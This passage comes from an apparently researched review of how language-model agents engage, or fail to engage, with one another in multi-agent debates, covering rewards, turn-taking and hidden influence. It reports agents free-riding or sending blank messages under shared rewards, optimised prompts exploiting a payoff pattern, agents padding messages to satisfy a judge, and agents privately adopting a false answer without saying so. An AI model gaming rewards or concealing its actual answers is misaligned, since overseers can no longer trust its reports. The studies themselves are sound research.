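Malenfant paired each agent with a scripted partner that always did its part, and varied how much the agent gave up to help and the size of its share. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when it would lose 0.05 and always helped when it would gain 0.05. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46.3% of the cases where it would lose by helping, and Claude Fable 5 in 97.9%, even though both understood the payoffs. Some of their explanations mentioned the loss and put the other agent's safety first.

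Fable was much less helpful without the scripted partner. When the lookup carried a penalty of 0.15, it helped in only 5.6% of cases. So current models can free-ride, but how often they do so depends heavily on the model and the setting. The models also read the payoffs in their prompts, so the experiment tests how they respond to stated incentives rather than what they learn from a shared reward.

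*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) also found differences between models. Reasoning models became free-riders in a game about contributing to a common fund, whereas Llama 3.3 70B contributed about as much as people did. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can give up independent reasoning under social pressure even when they exchange no messages, much as people tend to make less effort in larger teams.

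### Agents that learned to contribute nothing

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this kind of failure while training pairs of agents to solve maths problems together. One agent planned the solution and the other carried out the steps. Every turn by either agent received the same credit, based on whether the final answer was right.

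As training went on, the second agent increasingly sent blank messages, or summarised or copied the planner's. To measure its influence, the researchers stopped the model from using one message and checked how much this changed its predictions for the next message. The second agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero.

Zhang, Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to a formula that divides credit by the number of turns. If a right answer earns 1, each turn gets 1/2 in a two-turn conversation and 1/4 in a four-turn one. Training therefore reinforces each turn more strongly when a successful conversation is short. Conversations with blank or copied messages tended to be shorter early in training, so the formula favoured them.

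They argue that the formula also favours short conversations when the answer is wrong. But dividing a penalty among fewer turns makes it larger for each one, so the formula seems to favour long conversations in that case. The explanation therefore works best for problems that the agents usually solve.

Removing the division reduced the laziness but didn't end it. Prompting the trained agents to avoid trivial responses raised accuracy on one maths test from 74.4% to 75.6%, but the second agent still had less influence than before training. The researchers also rewarded messages that affected the next one, and taught the second agent to discard its earlier work when that work was misleading it. The resulting pair averaged 58.4% accuracy on seven tests, compared with 52.0% for the lazy pair and 55.1% for one agent trained alone.

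The study shows that rewarding agents for the right final answer can make them contribute less to each other's work, even when they take turns and can see every message. But a blank or copied message differs from the long, independent statements typical of parallel monologue.

### Training agents to use each other's answers

The partner an agent trains with also matters. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a game in which an agent that collaborates, perhaps by offering a partial idea, earns less at first than one that works alone. If enough collaboration takes place, both earn more later. In a two-turn version, the agent should collaborate if:

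(joint reward − solo reward) × chance that the partner collaborates ≥ solo reward − collaboration reward

If working alone earns 0.6, collaborating earns 0.4 at first, and successful collaboration earns 1, the condition becomes 0.4 × chance ≥ 0.2. The partner must then collaborate at least half the time. According to the paper, one collaborative act is enough for success, but the condition fits a game in which both agents must collaborate. An agent that trains with an unhelpful partner will therefore learn to work alone. In longer simulated games, agents tended to avoid collaboration even when a fixed partner collaborated 50% to 70% of the time, but two agents that learned together collaborated much more.

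Park and colleagues trained small language models together in debates. An agent's reward included the quality of its current answer and of every agent's later answers, so it could be rewarded for a message that helped a peer. In one test, they trained agents on questions about whether one statement follows from another, then gave them maths problems. Accuracy rose from 67.7% in the first turn to 72.0% in the third. Without this training, it fell from 67.7% to 64.0%.

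The training apparently taught the agents to get more out of the exchange, rather than just making them better at maths. When Park and colleagues trained and tested a model on maths, its accuracy without discussion stayed at about 61%. Training agents to imitate 1,280 of the best debates between untrained agents instead lowered accuracy in the third turn by 11.4 percentage points.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) used a different reward in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*. Three copies of a small model debated each question for two rounds. Training then favoured the final responses that agreed with the majority, which required no answer key.

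Samanta and colleagues compared training prompts with and without the other agents' responses. Including the responses raised individual agents' average accuracy in the final round in seven of eight combinations of model and test, and raised majority-vote accuracy in six.

The change in accuracy between rounds is a better measure of how much agents gained from their peers, because it allows for differences in starting accuracy. Averaged over the eight combinations, individual accuracy rose by 6.2 percentage points between rounds when training had included peer responses, and by 3.4 points when it hadn't. This is good evidence that agents can learn to make better use of what others write.

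The study by Samanta and colleagues is weaker evidence that trained agents learn to reply. They say that trained agents refer to each other's solutions more often, but they support this with example transcripts rather than a count. In one example, the trained agents all correctly solve a problem about a car's fuel use, and the second round consists of remarks such as "Perfect agreement on methodology". An untrained agent in another debate did better by pointing out that the others were adding travel time to a flight's departure time when they should have worked backwards. The training rewarded agreement with the majority, so it may also have encouraged conformity.

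### Credit for making a difference

A shared score can't show which agent helped. Counterfactual credit tries to solve this by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) compare the group's result with the result when one agent is removed:

credit for an agent = group's score − group's score without that agent

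If the library group reaches the right budget with or without C, C gets no credit. Assigning credit this way often improved results on maths problems, but the gains varied between models and tests.

Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026) use a simpler comparison in *MADA-RL*. Three agents called generators first answer a maths problem, and three critics read those answers and give their own. A critic's credit is:

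credit = 2 × (1 if the critic is right, otherwise 0) − 2 × (share of generators that were right) + length adjustment

The length adjustment is at most 0.5 in either direction and favours short correct answers. Without it, the credit is:

| Generators that were right | Critic is right | Critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 of 3 | 1.33 | −0.67 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | −1.33 |
| 3 of 3 | 0 | −2 |

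A critic gets the highest reward when it is right and all the generators are wrong. The reward is the same whether the critic finds their mistake or ignores their answers and solves the problem alone, so the formula doesn't directly reward engaging with those answers.

It may not even change much about what the critic learns. In every row, a right answer is worth exactly 2 more than a wrong one. In the standard theory of this kind of training, subtracting an amount that doesn't depend on the critic's answer can make learning more or less noisy, but doesn't change which answers the training favours on average.

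The results fit this. Accuracy was 41.9% with the counterfactual part and 41.1% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.095). Pulici and colleagues put more weight on how often critics corrected the generators' shared answer. The trained critics did so on 19.6% of questions, but the untrained base model did so on 18.5% in the same role, and another version of it with no training as a critic did so on 19.3%. They give no figure for critics trained without the counterfactual part, so the small advantage can't be attributed to that part.

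The correction rate also leaves out right answers that critics replaced with wrong ones. Average accuracy rose by only 5.2 percentage points from the generators' answers to the critics', which suggests that critics often did this.

A more direct method is to test individual messages. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) returns to the point where an agent spoke, substitutes other messages the agent could have written, and continues the conversation from each one. Suppose C tells B that the grant pays out a year late, and the group then reaches the right budget in 9 of 10 runs. If the alternatives average 5 of 10, C's reply gets a reward of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. This comes close to rewarding a useful reply, but it requires many extra runs and a way to score the final result.

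### Better results without more conversation

Malenfant's game shows why accuracy is a poor measure of engagement. When an automatic method rewrote the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to increase its score, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of agents that looked up information for each other fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The unsafe option in the game always had the highest visible value, and the new instructions exploited this pattern, so the agents no longer needed each other. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Agents in other kinds of training could also learn shortcuts that make discussion unnecessary, and a higher final score wouldn't show that they had.

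Malenfant then used pairs of cases that looked identical but had different unsafe options, so guessing from the pattern couldn't work. The new method gave credit for a lookup only if it improved the result. With the resulting instructions, Muse and Opus 4.8 reliably looked up the information, passed it on and used it. Smaller models often still failed to use the warnings they received. Rewards can therefore produce real communication, at least when the message is a short warning in a fixed format.

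But a prompt can get agents to engage without new training, as it did in Qian's debates, and addressing advice to a particular agent may also help. When Wu, Galley and colleagues prompted Llama to ask more questions, an LLM judge's rating of its interactivity rose from 46 to 62 out of 100 on document editing, compared with 92 after the best training. On maths problems, the prompt raised the rating only from 44 to 46. People who used the prompted version complained that it kept repeating questions.

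The lack of rewards for replying therefore explains what models do by default better than what they can do. Training may matter more for helping models judge when a question or objection is worth raising, which a fixed instruction can't do very well.

### Replies that only look responsive

The obvious remedy, having a judge score each message for engagement, might fail because agents could learn to satisfy the judge without engaging. In the library, C might write, "B raises an excellent point about the grant, which I have considered carefully," and then repeat its original budget. Because the message names B and mentions the grant, a careless judge might score it above "No, it pays out too late", which answers B.

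*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of training methods, describes a similar problem called communication padding. When a judge scores individual messages, agents learn to write longer ones for more credit. If the judge and the agents come from the same family of models, their standards can also drift together, making the score uninformative.

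One safeguard is to reward a behaviour only while agents are learning it. According to the survey, the developers of Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 other agents, gave it bonuses for dividing up work and for making sure those agents finished. They reduced both bonuses to zero during training, so that by the end they rewarded only the result of the task. The same approach might work for replies, though a model could stop replying once the bonus is gone if its replies don't improve the result.

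Scoring a message's effect is harder to game than scoring its wording, but it mainly measures influence. A confident assertion that happens to be right can score as high as a careful answer to an objection. The method also needs a result to score, such as the answer to a maths problem, and most forum threads and opinion debates don't have one. For those, developers would have to rely on a judge's opinion of the text, which agents can exploit by padding their messages.

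## The view that no agent is addressed or given the turn

If someone at a meeting asks Ben when the grant pays out, the norms of turn-taking oblige him to answer, even without a reward, and everyone will notice if he doesn't. Most programs that run agent conversations have no equivalent. They send every message to every agent and then prompt each one for another message, so no particular agent is obliged to reply to anyone.

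On this view, parallel monologue comes from a procedure in which no agent is addressed or given the turn, rather than from the models. The same agents would engage with each other if each message had an addressee who spoke next.

### How people take turns

Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson (1974), in *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, worked out the rules from recordings of ordinary conversations. People build their turns from units such as a sentence, a phrase or a single word, and listeners can usually tell when a unit is about to end. At that point, the following rules apply in order:

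1. If the speaker has chosen someone, that person has the right and the duty to speak next.
2. If not, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may continue, and the same rules apply at the end of the next unit.

To choose the next speaker, a person usually makes a remark that calls for a particular kind of reply and shows who should give it, perhaps with a name or a look. A question calls for an answer, a complaint for an apology or a denial, and a challenge for a defence. Linguists call the remark and its reply an adjacency pair. In one of the transcripts, someone challenges another person by objecting that it isn't break time yet, and the other person defends themselves by saying, "I finished my box, so shut up." If the chosen person says nothing, the others attribute the silence to that person rather than treating it as a lull in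 the conversation.

These rules also give people a reason to listen. Anyone who is willing to speak has to follow each remark to find out whether the speaker has chosen them or the turn is open. Their reply then shows how they understood the remark. If Ben has misunderstood the question, the person who asked it can correct him straight away. Sacks and colleagues found that the turn tends to go back to the previous speaker.

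### What broadcast removes

Suppose C asks, "B, is the grant certain?" in the library debate. In a typical broadcast procedure, A, B and C then all write new messages at once, so A and C don't wait for B's answer. B may answer, but its prompt only tells it to update its budget, and the program will start the next round and give B another turn whether or not it answers.

An agent in a broadcast can name another agent and ask it a question, but the question doesn't affect who speaks next. The agents also don't have to listen for their turn, because the program always gives them one.

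Broadcast may also encourage long messages. In conversation, someone else can start speaking at the end of any sentence, which keeps turns short. Sacks and colleagues observed that turns get longer the more a format fixes their order in advance, as debates and ceremonies do. Their work on this was preliminary and concerned people, but the observation is consistent with agents posting a complete statement every time.

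The turn-taking procedure can't be the whole explanation. Reddit doesn't give anyone the turn or oblige anyone to reply, yet about two-thirds of the comments in the Reddit communities that Zhang and colleagues studied were replies to other comments. Moltbook has the same reply function, but its threads are mostly flat. Agents apparently bring fewer conversational habits than people do to a site that doesn't enforce them.

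A fixed order of speakers does not have to produce monologue either. Formal debates between people set the order of every turn in advance, but they also label some turns as rebuttals, so the rules specify what speakers must do in those turns as well as who speaks.

### Ways of giving out turns

The table shows what would happen after C's question to B under five procedures.

| Procedure | Who writes after C | When B can answer |
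|---|---|---|
| Fixed order (A, B, C) | A | After A |
| Everyone at once | A, B and C | While the others write too |
| Moderator | Whoever the moderator picks | Immediately, if the moderator picks B |
| Bids to speak | The agent with the strongest bid | Immediately, if B's bid wins |
| Addressed reply | B | Immediately |

A fixed order is the easiest to program and gives every agent an equal share of turns, but it can't adapt when an agent asks a question. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* describes a framework in which nothing in the discussion can change the order, although a developer could add an LLM moderator that picks the next speaker. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) uses the same framework. In one of its formats, each agent sees only the previous agent's answer, which makes clear what to respond to but prevents the agent from answering anyone else.

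A moderator can send a question to the right agent, much as the chair of a meeting speaks after each contribution and chooses the next speaker. This works only if the moderator notices the question.

Bids leave more of the choice of speaker to the agents. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) points out that predicting the next speaker from the conversation so far has had limited success, and instead models how motivated each agent is to speak. *Shaping Opinion* (2026) combines bids with addressed replies. Its program scores every agent before each turn, but if the last speaker named someone, that overrides the scores. Another rule stops one agent from dominating the conversation, though a strict version could also cut short an exchange between two agents who still have something to settle.

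These studies don't compare the five procedures with one another, and there is little evidence that changing the order of speakers is enough by itself to prevent parallel monologue. In *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025), the program returned the turn to the previous participant 40% of the time, so that two agents could argue back and forth, and otherwise chose another at random. This had no consistent effect on how varied the discussions were. Variety doesn't measure how much agents engage with one another, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on replies.

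One of the discussions in that study supports the view. By chance, the program went a long time without giving a turn to an agent playing a troll. The other agents speculated about where the troll had gone and called on it to respond to their comments on its claims, but it couldn't answer without a turn. When it finally got one, it reacted badly to the pressure.

### Whether models know when to speak

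Agents that choose their own turns need to recognise when a remark calls for a reply from them. Researchers have mostly tested this with an assistant or a participant in a human conversation, not with groups of agents.

*Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 120,000 decision points from design meetings, company earnings calls and the television series *Friends*. At each pause, a model had to decide whether a particular participant should speak. A decision was correct if it matched what that participant had actually done. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions on *Friends*.

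| | Someone has addressed the participant | Not addressed, but a reply is expected | Others are talking among themselves | Others have only mentioned the participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.7% | 79.0% | 78.3% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.5% | 80.6% | 86.7% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 84.9% | 60.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 85.3% | 50.0% | 16.0% |

The participant should speak in the first two columns and stay silent in the last two. Most models spoke too readily, especially when someone had merely mentioned them.

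Bhagtani and colleagues mainly measure balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates for speaking and for staying silent. A model that always speaks scores 50%. The best of the eight models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 64.45% on earnings calls. The researchers conclude that models consistently fail at this task without special training.

However, three people who tried the *Friends* questions scored only 60% to 66%, with an average of 64%. They saw a different mix of cases from the models. Reweighting the models' results to match that mix gives about 68% for Gemini and 62% for GPT-5.2, so the strongest models seem about as good at the task as people reading the same transcript. The task involves some guessing, because several characters could reasonably speak next and the scriptwriters chose one.

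In meetings, though, these models more often stayed silent when they should have spoken. When someone had addressed a participant, Gemini chose to speak only 52.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 76.0%. This may be partly because a speaker in a meeting can address someone with a look, which a transcript leaves out. Fukuda and colleagues found that adding notes on where the speaker was looking raised Qwen3-14B's score for predicting the next speaker from 51.1 to 67.7 out of 100. Agents that communicate in text have no gaze to follow, so they depend on names. In the same study, people correctly predicted whether the speaker would change 75.0% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 69.8%, while always predicting a change would have been correct 64.6% of the time.

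Training raised the balanced accuracy of the small model Mistral 7B on meetings from 48.9% to 72.3%. Repeating the instructions made little difference, so the models probably hadn't just overlooked them. Explaining the task may help more. *Analysing Next Speaker Prediction in Multi-Party Conversation Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that models name one participant as the next speaker too often, and that telling them the rules of turn-taking reduces this bias.

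Training can also make a model too quiet. In *When2Speak*, Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16,000 group conversations that included an AI assistant, then trained other models to match when that assistant spoke and when it stayed silent. The table shows how this training changed Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Speaks when it should stay silent | Stays silent when it should speak |
|---|---|---|
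| Before training | 73.1% | 12.8% |
| After training on examples | 4.4% | 52.1% |
| After further reinforcement learning | 22.7% | 18.6% |

Silence was the right choice at most turns, so a model trained on the examples could do well by rarely speaking. Reinforcement learning, with rewards that weighed interruptions and missed chances to speak separately, improved the balance but brought back many interruptions. The conversations are synthetic, so these figures measure how closely a model matched GPT-4 Turbo's choices about when to speak. In 86.2% of the cases where the assistant spoke, nobody had addressed it by name, which makes the task harder than answering a direct question.

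### Advice from each agent to every other agent

A program can avoid the problem of timing by deciding which agent should respond to which. Bao, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Answer Sharing* with TrueMAD, a method that adds one step to ordinary multi-agent debate.

Four agents first answer a question independently. Each agent then writes separate advice to each of the other three, based on the question, its own answer and the answer of the agent it is advising. It can support that answer, point out a mistake, suggest an improvement or ask a question. Every agent then receives all four answers and the three pieces of advice addressed to it, labelled by sender, and writes a new answer, but it doesn't have to accept the advice. The agents repeat the advice and revision steps until each has answered five times.

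This takes many more messages. With N agents, the number of pieces of advice before each revision is:

N × (N − 1)

Four agents therefore write 4 × 3 = 12 pieces of advice per revision, or 48 over four revisions. They also write 4 × 5 = 20 answers, for a total of 68 messages, compared with 20 in an ordinary debate. Seven agents would write 168 pieces of advice and 35 answers.

Extra computation can improve answers by itself, so Bao and colleagues also tested two procedures with the same number of extra messages. In one, the agents' answers went into 12 general notes addressed to no one, and the program gave each agent three notes at random. In the other, each agent received three critiques it had written of its own answer. A further version kept the ordinary procedure but told agents to evaluate the others' answers and offer support, counterarguments or questions.

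The table shows the percentage of agents' final answers that were correct, averaged over three runs with the small open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions.

| Procedure | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | TruthfulQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 29.8 | 54.1 | 77.9 | 53.9 |
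| Ordinary debate with the general instruction | 30.4 | 55.3 | 78.0 | 54.5 |
| General notes | 31.5 | 56.4 | 77.1 | 55.0 |
| Self-critique | 33.3 | 54.6 | 75.2 | 54.4 |
| TrueMAD | 35.4 | 58.0 | 79.3 | 57.6 |

TrueMAD beat ordinary debate by 3.62 percentage points on average, general notes by 2.57 and self-critique by 3.19. The general instruction added only about 0.6 points. On AIME, TrueMAD beat ordinary debate by 3.7 points with Qwen3-32B and by 4.4 with GPT-4.1 mini. None of these models is close to today's best.

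The advice made agents better at keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. In ordinary debates on AIME, agents were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one. With TrueMAD, they were about twice as likely to correct a wrong answer as to abandon a right one. When only one of the four agents was right, the chance that another would also be right after the next revision rose from 25% to 55% on AIME, with smaller gains on the other tests.

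Most groups still failed when no more than one agent began with the right answer. Their final answers were right 15% to 17% of the time with TrueMAD, compared with 7% to 10% in ordinary debate.

Bao and colleagues also measured engagement by having DeepSeek-V4-Flash score every revised answer from 1 to 10 for how precisely it addressed a specific argument. The average across the three tests was 3.6 in ordinary debate, 4.3 with the general instruction and 4.7 with TrueMAD. The general instruction produced almost two-thirds of the improvement in rebuttal without changing the procedure, although it barely improved accuracy. This weakens the claim that agents talk past one another mainly because no one addresses them. Telling them to respond to each other makes them engage considerably more, as it did in Qian's debates, and addressed advice seems to matter more for making the responses useful.

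These scores come from one AI judge. They also remain fairly low, perhaps because TrueMAD addresses a specific challenge to an agent but, unlike human turn-taking, doesn't oblige the agent to answer. The agent can take this advice into account without mentioning it. When the adviser comments again, it sees the agent's new answer but not its own previous advice, so it can't easily tell whether the agent considered its point.

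The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of addressing someone, either. When notes were allocated at random, a note about C's mistake might go to A. TrueMAD may therefore have done better because each agent received feedback on its own answer from an agent that had worked on the problem separately. Bao and colleagues call the comparison "supporting rather than definitive causal evidence" because each procedure started from its own set of first answers.

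### When agents have to reply

An agent that is required to reply may give an empty reply, as people sometimes do. Sacks and colleagues quote an anthropologist's account of a society in which people spoke in order of rank. Each speaker was expected to begin by agreeing with the previous one, who was older and knew best, and could then express the opposite view without giving offence. An agent might likewise praise the last message and then carry on with its own statement.

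TrueMAD gives agents many opportunities to do this, because every agent must advise every other agent even if they agree. If all four agents agree, none of the 12 pieces of advice concerns a disagreement. If three agree and one doesn't, six do. Advice between agents that agree can still help, such as by giving an agent with the right answer a reason to resist a wrong majority, but much of it may add little. The higher rebuttal scores suggest that the debates weren't full of empty replies, though the judge scored the revised answers rather than the advice. Bao and colleagues didn't test letting agents decline to give advice.

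Hildebrandt (2026) makes letting agents decline central to a design in *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications*. The paper imagines a group of agents that supports the operators of a nuclear power plant without controlling the plant. One agent watches the alarms, another looks up procedures, another challenges weak claims, and a coordinator prepares short briefings.

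If every agent receives every message, several may answer the same question before seeing each other's replies. Agents may also answer at length whenever they can, which gives the operators too much to read. Hildebrandt therefore reserves broadcast for cases where several independent views are worth the repetition. Otherwise, a person or the coordinator addresses one agent. For a serious event, a script can set the order of work, such as checking the signal before discussing which procedure applies. After each turn, a separate evaluator can privately assess whether the discussion has advanced and who should speak next.

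An agent with nothing to add sends a pass message that gives the reason. It may have no new information, another agent may already have answered, or the question may fall outside its role. The program records the message but doesn't treat it as a prompt for more replies. The record lets an operator tell an agent that chose not to speak from one that never received the question or stopped working.

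This is a design argument without an experiment. Passing also has a risk, because each agent may have a good reason to leave a question to the others, and then nobody answers it. Results from Nama and colleagues suggest that the risk is real, since models that had learned not to interrupt missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken.

Instead of relying on the agents' judgement, a program could request advice only between agents whose answers differ. If four agents split three to one, this would cut the advice before each revision from 12 messages to six. But agents that agree would no longer advise each other, even though they may have reached the same answer by different reasoning, with one of them reasoning wrongly.

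## The view that agents influence each other without saying so

On the dissenting view, in much of what looks like parallel monologue, the agents do influence each other's decisions but don't show it in what they write. For example, C replied that the library could afford both but didn't mention the grant that made this possible.

If this view is right, other agents' messages should change an agent's answers even when the agent doesn't mention those messages. There is good evidence that the messages change answers, but fewer studies check whether agents mention them in their replies.

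### Forcing an early answer

Batra and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence. They wrote or collected 2,400 questions, divided equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and safety. Examples include whether bats are blind and whether legislators should face strict term limits. The agents debated each question for three rounds or, in the control, reconsidered it alone for three rounds.

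The researchers forced early answers by cutting off an agent's written reasoning at different points, adding the opening of a final-answer line and checking which option the model rated most probable. The table covers only agents that ended up changing their answer. It gives the share whose early answer, forced at the very start of the reasoning, already matched the new one.

| Model | After reading the other agents | After reconsidering alone |
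|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

Among agents that kept their old answer, the early answer matched it 97% to 99% of the time. It was therefore rare for an agent to change its answer after reading the others and then reason its way back to the old one.

The gap between debate and the control may exaggerate the effect, though. An agent that reconsiders alone has only its own answer in the prompt and may repeat it when forced to answer at once, while a debating agent could also repeat another agent's answer. One check on Qwen gives some support for this explanation. When the researchers inserted the model's reasoning about a different question before the forced answer, the gap shrank from 43 points to 5, mostly because the control rate rose from 22.3% to 48.0%. The debate rate also fell, to 52.6%. Neutral filler of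 the same length left the gap at 47 points.

An early answer also may not be a settled decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained simple classifiers to read a model's answer from its internal state while it reasoned. Just before Qwen3.5-4B mentioned a wrong option, one classifier could identify that option 96.6% of the time, but another could identify the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. What looks like a decision may therefore be only what the model is about to write. With another model and other questions, the final answer was easier to identify than the option about to be mentioned. Batra and colleagues made the model give an answer instead of reading its internal state, so these results are a reason for caution about their finding but don't refute it.

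Single models also seem to settle on answers before they finish explaining them. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models typically reach a stable answer well before their reasoning ends. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, altered a model's choice by changing its internal state, and the model often then justified the new choice.

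Written reasoning still reduces other agents' influence somewhat. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 open models the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models adopted it in 13.3% of cases when they answered directly and in 6.7% when they reasoned first. The participants gave no arguments for their answer, which may have made it easier to reject than a fully argued position in a debate.

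### What carries the influence

Batra and colleagues also measured how strongly a message pulls an agent. If the agent's previous answer was X and another agent answered Y, the adoption margin is:

adoption margin = log p(Y) − log p(X)

Here p(X) and p(Y) are the probabilities the model gives to the two answers, and the logarithm is natural. A negative margin means X is still the more probable answer. If p(X) is 0.6 and p(Y) is 0.3, the margin is log 0.3 − log 0.6 = −0.69, so a message has to add more than 0.69 to the margin to change the agent's answer.

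The researchers compared the effects of the others' full messages, their final answers alone and their reasoning alone. With Qwen, the answers added 0.59 to the margin, the reasoning 1.31 and the full messages 1.95. The reasoning's share was therefore 1.31 ÷ (0.59 + 1.31), or 69%. It was 60% with Gemma. On the values questions, it was 70.0% with Qwen, 65.8% with Llama and 68.4% with Gemma. These shares are approximate because the two effects add up to less than the full effect with Llama and more with Gemma. The reasoning probably also revealed the answer in many cases, even without its last line.

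Still, these agents seem to do more than count votes. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* found something similar with other models, using 500 cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to yield. GPT-4o adopted a wrong answer 64.4% of the time when it was given alone and 87.0% of the time when it came with plausible but wrong reasoning. Adding such reasoning raised the rate from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Text that looked like reasoning but solved nothing made GPT-4o more likely to adopt the answer and DeepSeek less likely, so the specific argument mattered more consistently than the appearance of reasoning.

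The source of a message matters too. In one test, Batra and colleagues swapped the labels showing which response was the agent's own and which was another agent's, without changing the wording of either. In another, they described the other agent as a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions. The table shows how much each change added to the margin.

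| Change | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other agent's text labelled as the agent's own | 0.749 | 1.086 | 1.302 |
| Track record strong instead of poor | 0.560 | 0.876 | 1.905 |
| Professor instead of ordinary person | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.793 |

In the example above, a shift of 0.749 moves the margin from −0.69 to about +0.06, just enough to change the choice to Y. If the two answers still have a combined probability of 0.9, Y has about 0.46 and X about 0.44. Moving the text elsewhere in the prompt changed the margin by 0.032 at most, so the label accounts for almost all of the effect.

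An agent therefore gives extra weight to whatever the program presents as its own words. This could help explain why some agents hold on to their answers in a debate, but it doesn't apply equally to every model. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three scripted agents give the same wrong answer to a model that had just answered correctly. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when the researchers hid it. Llama-3.1-8B gave in less often when its earlier answer was hidden, on 71% of questions instead of 90%.

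Considering a track record is sensible, and all three models gave it more weight than a title. On each model, a professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description. But models also respond to labels that carry no information. When Soffer and colleagues assigned a model to Group Blue and the other participants to Group Green, the model adopted their wrong answer in 4.2% of cases, compared with 13.3% without groups. Most such effects shrank when the models reasoned first. Someone reading only the replies would not know that the group label had mattered unless the agent mentioned it.

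### Answers that agents hold but don't state

None of this shows that agents leave the influence out of their replies. Batra and colleagues report that Qwen agents referred to the others at a rate of about 20% throughout twelve-round debates, while the rate for Llama agents rose from 39.3% to 60.3%. Those figures are not limited to replies in which another agent had changed the answer, and an agent can mention another without responding to what it said.

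On some policy and moral questions, Qwen's forced answers changed 15 to 20 percentage points more often than its written ones. But on the same kinds of questions, the forced answers changed even more often when the agents reconsidered alone, so hidden influence from other agents may not have caused the gap.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested the claim more directly in *Believed but Not Said*. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and up to three of them kept asserting the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents the question. An LLM judge labelled each public message as endorsing the false answer, rejecting it, hedging or ignoring it.

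With no adversary, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. One adversary raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. With three adversaries, agents gave the false answer privately after 51.6% of the turns in which they had already seen it, but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%.

In one discussion about where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born, the adversaries claimed Orchies instead of Amsterdam. An agent called Grace privately answered Orchies both before and after its turn. In the chat, it said that many of the others had come across Amsterdam, and it asked about the discrepancy without giving its own answer.

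The table shows what agents did publicly when their private answer was false.

| Public message | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Ignored the false answer | 36.6% |
| Endorsed it | 34.3% |
| Hedged | 21.2% |
| Rejected it | 7.4% |

The turns in which agents ignored the false answer fit the dissenting view best, because those agents didn't respond to the others in their text, even though the others had very probably led them to change their answer. Grace's hedged message, by contrast, responded to what the others had written and only left out Grace's own position, so it was a case of hidden influence but not of parallel monologue.

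Some agents may have changed their answer only after they spoke, but this can't explain much of the result. In 87.7% of the turns with a false private answer, the agent had already given that answer before the round. When the researchers later asked for the agents' own view, rather than one based on their knowledge and the discussion, the agents repeated 86.4% of their false answers, so they hadn't just been summarising the chat.

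The figures for public answers are less certain than those for private ones. A second LLM agreed with 87.5% of the labels for private answers, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a judge can easily miss an implicit endorsement in a chat. The agents also had no instruction to state their answer each time. The rates may not apply to ordinary discussions, because a group in which several members repeat a falsehood is a harsher test.

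Agents can also change what they write more than what they represent internally. Ni and Zou studied this with questions such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To answer "Madrid", the model has to work out "Spain", which nobody in the conversation mentions. Three scripted agents then claimed the answer was Rome. When a model agreed with them, Ni and Zou checked whether it still represented "Spain" internally.

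In three of the four models, the missing word was often among the 100 words the model ranked most likely. It appeared there more often than an unrelated word did, by 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 22 for Qwen3.6-27B. For Llama the difference was only 3 points, but it rose to 25 when the researchers hid the model's earlier answer.

A model can work out "Spain" from the question alone while it writes "Rome", though Ni and Zou don't claim that the models still believed their first answer. Strengthening the signal for the missing word sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models, but not in Gemma or Llama. Someone judging by the written answer can therefore overestimate how much persuasion took place, whereas in the discussions run by Huang and colleagues they would have underestimated it.

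### Errors that the agents share

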